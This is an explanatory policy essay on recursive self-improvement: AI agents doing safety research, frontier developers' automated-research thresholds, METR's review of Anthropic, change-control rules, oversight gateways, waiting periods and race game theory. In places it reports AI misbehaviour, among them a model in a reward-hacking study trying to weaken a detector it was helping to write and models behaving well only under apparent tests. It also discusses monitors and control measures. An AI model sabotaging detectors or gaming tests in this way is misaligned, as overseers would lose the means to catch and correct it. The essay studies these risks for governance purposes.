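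People also lose their knowledge of the system. Engineers learn how code works by reviewing it, and they need that knowledge when something fails. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". It makes sense to reserve human review for changes where a mistake would do the most harm, such as changes to graders, monitors, access permissions and the code that trains the next model.

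### Delegating safety research

If AI speeds up the development of more capable models, it might speed up safety research too. In April 2026, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to find better ways of training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

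The agents designed every experiment themselves, but the comparison was uneven because they worked about 800 hours, while two people working a normal week put in about 80. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products. Because the agents made so many attempts to raise one score, some of the gain may have come from methods that suited that particular test.

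Someone also has to decide which safety ideas deserve attention, and the results depend heavily on how accurate that judgement is. Suppose agents produce 100 safety proposals, 10 of which are good, and a judge is equally accurate on good and bad ones. With 60% accuracy, the judge accepts 6 good proposals and 36 bad ones, so 14% of those accepted are good. With 80% accuracy, it accepts 8 good and 18 bad, and the share rises to 31%. Neither judge is reliable enough to decide alone, but the more accurate one leaves people half as many bad proposals to test.

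Anthropic's experiment suggests that agents can make progress on a safety problem when people give them a clear measure of success. But the most worrying failures, such as a model that behaves well only because its situation looks like a test, are the hardest to measure. Developers should therefore have people choose the problems and measures. Even then, safety research could fall behind work on making models more capable, because much of that work already has clear measures of success.

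Delegation also requires trust in the agents. In Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking, the model sometimes tried to weaken a detector it was helping to write. An agent that did this in real safety research would damage the tools that overseers need to catch it. People should therefore reproduce important results with code and data that the agents cannot change.

### Thresholds for automated research

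The leading developers have written safety frameworks that name levels of AI-driven research at which they must take further safety measures, but the frameworks measure different things. The Anthropic entry below follows Cotra's description of the threshold in the July 2026 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The other entries come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

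| Company | What triggers the threshold | What must follow | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | A public account of the risks and safeguards in its risk reports | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI that helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Stronger security | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
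| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards | As above, with oversight by a board committee |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use that has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use | Internal governance councils |
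| Google DeepMind, automation | AI that can do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost | As above, with stricter security | Internal governance councils |

Anthropic's requirements used to be more specific. Under the May 2025 version of its policy, a model that reached a similar threshold needed security strong enough to stop governments from stealing it, and probably also a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to rely mainly on regular risk reports and dropped an earlier promise to pause unilaterally if safeguards fell behind.

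By the time a company has enough data to confirm that its rate of progress has doubled, it has been working at the faster rate for months. Thresholds based on ability, such as whether a model can replace a research team, could give earlier warning, but they are hard to test. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that an extreme "intelligence explosion" may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. It adds that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to publish.

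In each framework, the company that would bear the cost of crossing a threshold also decides whether it has crossed it.

### Judging whether Anthropic crossed its threshold

METR has twice reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about automated research. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people, answer options that were too coarse, and leading or unclear framing. It had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

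By August, the argument had shifted to how much AI was speeding up research. According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged in the public version of its new risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but also called it "plausible" that the overall speedup had exceeded 2. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

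METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two judgements are consistent because an early warning is meant to come before the danger. In November, Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had crossed the policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

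The available numbers do not settle the matter:

| Measurement | Acceleration | Compared with 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading indicator in the August report | 1.97 | Just below |
| METR's main estimate in November | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | On either side |
| Other ways of analysing the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 | On either side |
| Including all developers' models | 1.4 | Below |
| METR's main estimate, counting only AI's 80% share | About 1.7 | Below |

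Whether the threshold has been met depends as much on its wording as on the data. METR compared the new rate with an average that included a slow period, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was, say, 20% above METR's average, an acceleration of 1.9 times becomes about 1.6 times. The threshold also depends on whether a doubling is plausibly attributable to AI. If this means "mostly due to AI", an overall doubling could be enough, but if AI must have doubled the rate by itself, the overall acceleration would have to be more than 2 times.

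The decision then depends on where the burden of proof lies. Taken at face value, METR's interval means that the true figure is about as likely to be above 2 as below it. A company that must act only when it is 90% sure it has crossed the threshold can therefore carry on as before, but one that must act unless it is 90% sure it has not crossed it has to act now. The stricter rule makes more sense for an early warning, because a false alarm leads to some extra security and review, while a late alarm could come after the next model has already helped to build its successor.

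## Laws and outside checks

Under their own safety frameworks, AI companies decide whether their research has become dangerously fast. For many other products, an outside authority makes this kind of decision. When medical software will change after approval, regulators already ask its maker to describe the changes in advance, along with the tests each change must pass.

### Products that keep learning

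The European Union's AI Act places strict requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn once they are on the market. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "feedback loops", in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs.

Suppose hospital software flags X-rays that seem to show a collapsed lung, and trains on the reports that radiologists later write. Of 100 patients with the condition, it flags 92. The radiologists look less closely at the other eight images and find the condition in only four. Their reports describe the remaining four patients as healthy, so the software learns to treat those misses as correct. The developer could counter this by having radiologists who haven't seen the software's output read a random sample of the images.

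Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". If the system continues to learn, changes don't count as substantial modifications if the developer specified them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

Neither provision has practical effect yet. The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026 to listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that EU negotiators agreed on in May 2026, moves these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

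The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement, the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. A device's maker submits the plan with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the method.

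### A worked example: software that reads chest X-rays

Suppose the collapsed-lung software has approval to flag X-rays of adults for a radiologist's urgent attention. An invented plan might sort future changes like this:

| Change | Approved in advance? | Test, or reason for a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the same network on adult X-rays from more hospitals | Yes | Detection and false-alarm rates on a fixed set of images that the developer never trains on, overall and for each patient group |
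| Support another X-ray machine with similar image quality | Yes | The same rates, on images from that machine |
| Adjust the alarm threshold within a stated range | Yes | The same rates, plus the number of alarms per day |
| Use the software on children | No | Different patients |
| Look for pneumonia as well | No | A new medical purpose |
| Clear images without a radiologist | No | A mistake would do more harm |
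| Loosen the tests in the plan | No | The approval depended on them |

The plan also needs a pass mark. Suppose the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate must be at least 90%. A retrained version detects 376 of the 400 collapsed lungs in the fixed set, or 94%. The margin of error is 2.3 percentage points, so the lower end is 91.7% and the version passes.

On images from a new machine, the same version finds 46 of 50 collapsed lungs, or 92%. With so few images, the margin is 7.5 points and the lower end is 84.5%, so the software fails for that machine. If 92% is the true rate, the developer needs about 700 images of collapsed lungs from the new machine to pass. Until then, hospitals can't use the software on images from that machine.

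### Why this model fits frontier systems poorly

The X-ray software has one purpose, so testing it on a fixed set of images can measure most of what matters about it. A frontier model (one of the most capable general models) has thousands of uses, and retraining it for one can change its behavior in others. For example, training on insecure code has made models misbehave in unrelated conversations.

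A change control plan also requires the maker to know roughly what changes it will make. When AI agents help to build a successor, they discover many of the changes as they work. A developer could describe routine changes in advance, such as filtering data with a known program, but not a new training method that an agent has yet to invent.

Legal checks can also come too late. Product law mostly applies when a company puts something on the market, and the AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development before that point. A company can therefore use one model to build the next before releasing either. Reviews are also slow compared with AI development. The FDA aims to decide ordinary medical device applications within 90 days of review time. If a company finished a new model every three months, each decision would arrive at about the same time as the next model.

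Part of the approach still applies. Like the X-ray company, frontier developers could set their tests before the work begins and weaken them only with outside permission. The acceptance tests for self-modification would then cover the developer as well as the agent.

### What current rules require of frontier developers

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. They have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Under the code, developers must always assess four risks, including loss of control. The model capabilities it lists for them to consider include automating AI research and development, self-improvement, and modifying the environment the model runs in.

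Developers that sign the code also promise to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The code doesn't set a speed at which automated research becomes unacceptable, so each company chooses its own threshold. Under the Act, the Commission can order a company to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can therefore stop sales, but it is less clear whether it could stop a company from using a model internally.

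California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from using their own models internally, such as a model getting around the company's oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their internal risk assessments, normally every three months, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million.

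SB 53 doesn't list automated AI research as a separate risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A company that doubled the speed of its research would have to report this only if it related to one of those risks. The law relies on disclosure and gives no official the power to halt a training run.

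Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) argues that directors of companies deploying recursive self-improvement already risk liability under the duty of oversight in Delaware company law. Under this duty, directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks and must not ignore warnings. The duty might persuade a board to ask for better reports, but shareholders usually enforce it in court after something has gone wrong.

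### Who may stop the work, and who may restart it

Several groups have proposed rules specifically for self-improving AI. The table shows, for each proposal, who could stop the work, on what evidence, and who could restart it.

| Proposal | Who may stop the work | On what evidence | Who may restart it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Any of the monitoring systems, automatically; people, by refusing to approve a successor | A monitor's own judgement of an action; a written case for changes that are hard to reverse | A person on an external review panel |
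| Amodei's outline for a US law | The government, which could block releases and internal training | An unacceptable risk to the public | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| Waiting period in the same outline | Nobody has to decide; it applies to every significantly more capable model | The model's capabilities | It ends after 60 to 90 days unless an agency extends it |
| Anthropic's current measures | The company | Its own view of its security and alignment | The company |
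| International halt (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) | The countries in the agreement | The danger of further advances in capability | The halt lasts until development can proceed without catastrophic risks |

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has the most detailed plan for daily oversight. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) describes AI systems that do research and can act only through a single gateway. The gateway is ordinary software, not an AI model, that records every action and can stop any of them. People sort the expected work into risk levels beforehand. Routine work runs at full speed, but a change to the next model's training or tests needs human approval. One monitor comes from the company and a second from a different AI provider. The second reports to an external panel, which can bypass the company's board and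 go to a government body.

Any monitor can freeze a run, but only a person on the external panel can release it. This matters because a company losing money during a freeze has a strong reason to call it a false alarm. But the arrangement could be a heavy burden for the panel. Anthropic's live monitor blocked roughly 21,000 agent decisions in August 2026. If 1% of those blocks had frozen a run, the panel would have had about 210 freezes to review that month, or about seven a day. A panel with that workload might release runs after a quick look, or press for less sensitive monitors.

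A person would always have to approve creating or promoting a successor. Ginns and colleagues describe this as a brake on the loop between generations. They tested the whole structure on paper against five imagined incidents, each based on behavior seen in real experiments, and found that it would have stopped three before they took effect. This is a useful check of the design, but nobody has yet tried it on a working research system.

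A brake between generations works only if everyone agrees on what counts as a new generation, and a company that updates its model a little every week has no obvious boundary. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, is working on this problem. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The threshold could depend on how the work is organised, for example on whether an AI system both proposes a change and decides to keep it. An inspector can check this more easily than a rate of progress, and can do so before the work speeds up.

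### Amodei's outline and Anthropic's own delay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for US legislation on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It has five elements: mandatory risk assessments, outside tests and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and a principle called "pacing the frontier". According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), the rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier. The embedded evaluators would be outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, modeled on bank supervisors. "Pacing the frontier" would block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

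Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei chose a waiting period because recursive self-improvement is a spectrum. He wants to draw a line between using AI to filter data or speed up calculations, which companies have done for years, and having models build their successors with no human involvement.

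A waiting period is simple to enforce because an inspector needs only a date and a record of which model did the research. But unlike a freeze under the Centre's plan, it ends by default. If evaluators find a serious fault on day 59, the work will still begin a day later unless an agency acts first.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, though safety and security work can begin at once. The company has also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic did this mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, that no security incident prompted the delay, and that the company would extend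 it if necessary.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models. According to Parekh, the pause will last until Anthropic's filters for detecting misuse improve, and the company is moving more than 100 technical staff into safety and security work. Anthropic gives something up by taking these steps, which makes them more credible than a statement of concern. But Parekh notes that the company calls them experiments, not permanent commitments, so it can end them whenever it chooses.

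### Calls for international agreement

In July, 1,386 employees of the leading companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). They argue that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to coordinate a slowdown. They ask for the option to pace development, but don't specify who would use it or when.

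In September, a group of heads of state issued a joint "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued that month during the UN General Assembly, also urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement.

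On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports his concern that recursive self-improvement could remove people from the process. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) says that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The agreement can limit self-improvement only if it defines "control" in terms that an inspector can verify, because a person who approves every successor without understanding it would satisfy a loose definition.

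### What evidence would be enough

Setting conditions for the work to go ahead is harder than it may seem. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an October event, organised by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, where a working group had to list specific, achievable conditions for proceeding with recursive self-improvement. One member declined to take part because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The rest filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from fixing computer security weaknesses to ensuring that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

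Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, thinks the suggestions differed so much because people were imagining different outcomes. Some imagined a stronger version of today's AI, which mostly acts through computers. Others pictured AI that runs factories and robots but still reasons in terms people can follow. The most extreme possibility was AI whose concepts are beyond human understanding.

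Conitzer doubts that a judge deciding on bail would often overrule a computer that labels someone "high-risk". People would find it even harder to reject a superhuman system's argument that its successor is safe. This is a good reason to require evidence that people can check themselves, such as tests they wrote and kept hidden from the system, and to refuse approval when only the AI can assess the evidence.

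### How much time a delay buys

Critics argue that Anthropic's measures slow the work very little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives forecasts from the AI Futures Project, which models how AI might accelerate its own development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's latest model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability.

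| Measure | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Lifland's second row covers waits of 60 to 90 days. In his model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the next model's training can presumably start with better methods.

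The waits achieve less than their length might suggest because researchers keep using the previous model. Suppose that a company finishes a model every 90 days. The newest doubles the speed of research, and the one before it makes research 1.8 times as fast. With a 60-day wait, the average over each cycle is:

(60 × 1.8 + 30 × 2.0) / 90 = 1.87

The wait therefore slows research by about 7%. If the previous model made research only 1.2 times as fast, the average would be 1.47, a slowdown of 27%. A waiting period slows research most when each model is a large advance on the last, which is also when overseers most need time to study it. A company could weaken the rule by advancing in many small steps, none of which counts as "significantly greater". Lifland's forecasts generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement.

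These forecasts come from one family of models, so they don't independently confirm each other, and Lifland describes his figures as highly uncertain medians. The forecasts also measure only the delay to future milestones. Spending six weeks securing a model's weights could be worthwhile even if it barely delayed dangerous capabilities, because the company would be better protected when they arrived. But the forecasts do count against the larger claim for pacing. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's earlier argument that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and they find that the current proposals would not produce that long a delay.

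### Regulatory capture, liability and secrecy

Another objection is that large companies are writing rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). A rich company can afford expensive tests and licensed evaluators more easily than a challenger can, and a company that helps write a safety standard can choose one it already meets.

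In September, Sacks had proposed that the companies slow down voluntarily and that product liability, rather than an approval system, discipline them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also suggested that public fears of AI were overblown, telling CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). In Europe, strict new liability rules apply from December 9, 2026.

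Amodei's outline addresses part of the objection. It would exempt companies well behind the frontier, but the risk of capture remains for those just behind the leaders, which the rules would cover. It would also leave states free to pass stronger laws in most areas and keep existing liability in place, so a company that complied with the new law could still have to pay for harm it caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that liability is vital but not enough by itself. Courts award damages only after the harm, and a company can't pay more than it owns. If a disaster would cost $5 trillion and the company is worth $1 trillion, liability covers at most a fifth of the loss.

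The public also has to take much on trust, as the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic showed. Salvaggio adds that METR, although independent, has close ties to the industry it monitors. Some secrecy is reasonable, and the Centre's plan would partly make up for it by having the gateway keep a copy of its records outside the company for outsiders to check. Regulators could see everything, while the public would get the conclusions and a description of what was left out. This would work only if regulators were willing to contradict the company.

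### The case for a full halt

Some critics think slowing down is the wrong aim. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing to 50 km/h doesn't remove the danger, and that Anthropic's 14-day wait is more like slowing to 85. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the company.

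Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown, mainly because he thinks making superintelligence safe will probably take many years. If negotiations failed because China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. According to Parekh, Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. A 60-day wait that delays the automation of most office work by 3.5 to 5 months could use up most of a six-month lead, so the United States could not slow down for years by itself without falling behind.

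*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes halting dangerous AI advances while preserving access to current, safe AI applications. The institute has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction.

Opponents mostly argue that a halt can't be achieved. Ginns and colleagues point out that every leading developer in every major jurisdiction would have to agree, and that there would have to be a way to verify that they had stopped. They see no such agreement coming. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that even a slowdown was "literally impossible", because some company leaders would never accept one. Amodei considers a halt both infeasible and undesirable. He wants to keep authoritarian states from building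 powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The argument that a halt isn't feasible is strong today, but it is a weaker reason not to prepare for one. A halt lacks several main requirements, including verification, and in their letter, the employees ask governments to develop verification tools. These tools would also be useful for a slowdown or a waiting period, so people who disagree about a halt can still support building them.

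### Whether to start when a rival might

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do, can be used to analyze the argument that a rival will go ahead anyway. Conitzer considers two companies or countries that each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player that starts gains a benefit of 1, but each process causes an expected damage of r, which both players suffer equally.

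Conitzer first assumes that the risks add up, so two processes are expected to do twice the damage of one. Alternatively, the risk may be entirely shared, so that self-improvement is either disastrous whoever starts it or safe for everyone, and a second process adds no danger. The table shows player A's payoffs, and player B's mirror them.

| Assumption | Both start | Only A starts | Only B starts | Neither starts |
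|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks add up, r = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Risks add up, r = 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Risks add up, r = 1.5 | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Shared risk, r = 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

With added risks and r at 0.75, A does better by starting whatever B does. If B starts, A gets −0.5 by starting and −0.75 by not starting. If B doesn't start, A gets 0.25 by starting and 0 by not starting. The same is true for B, so both start and end up at −0.5, although both would have preferred that neither did. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which people often use to describe the AI race. It arises only when r is between 0.5 and 1. When r is lower, both players gain even if both start. When r is higher, starting hurts the player that does it whatever the other does, so a rival's recklessness is no reason to start.

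When the risk is shared and r is 1.5, the game is different and is called a Stag Hunt. If B holds back, A should too, because 0 is better than −0.5. But if B starts, A bears the full risk either way and does better by starting too and getting the benefit, because −0.5 is better than −1.5. Both holding back and both starting are therefore stable outcomes, once both players expect them. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Each would leave the candles unlit if living there alone, but may light them expecting the other to do the same.

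In this game, A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to start. Call that probability q. Starting gives A −0.5 in every case, while holding back gives −1.5 × q. Holding back is therefore better if q is below one third. For any r above 1, the general condition is:

q < (r − 1) / r

If r is 3, A should hold back unless it thinks B is more than 67% likely to start. If r is 10, the threshold is 90%. The more dangerous the players believe self-improvement to be, the less assurance each needs that the other will hold back. Inspections and shared records could help by lowering each side's estimate of the chance that the other will start, even if they could not make it zero.

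Conitzer expects the truth to lie somewhere between added and shared risk. The model also assumes that both players face the same damage and agree on its size, but in practice the main dispute is about r itself, because people who want to proceed usually think it is small. The model also treats the decision as pressing a single button, while real developers move toward recursive self-improvement gradually. Conitzer suggests that a clearly defined red line could turn this drift into a definite decision. Without one, companies may carry on simply because they are used to everyone pushing ahead, even though the risk is now much larger.
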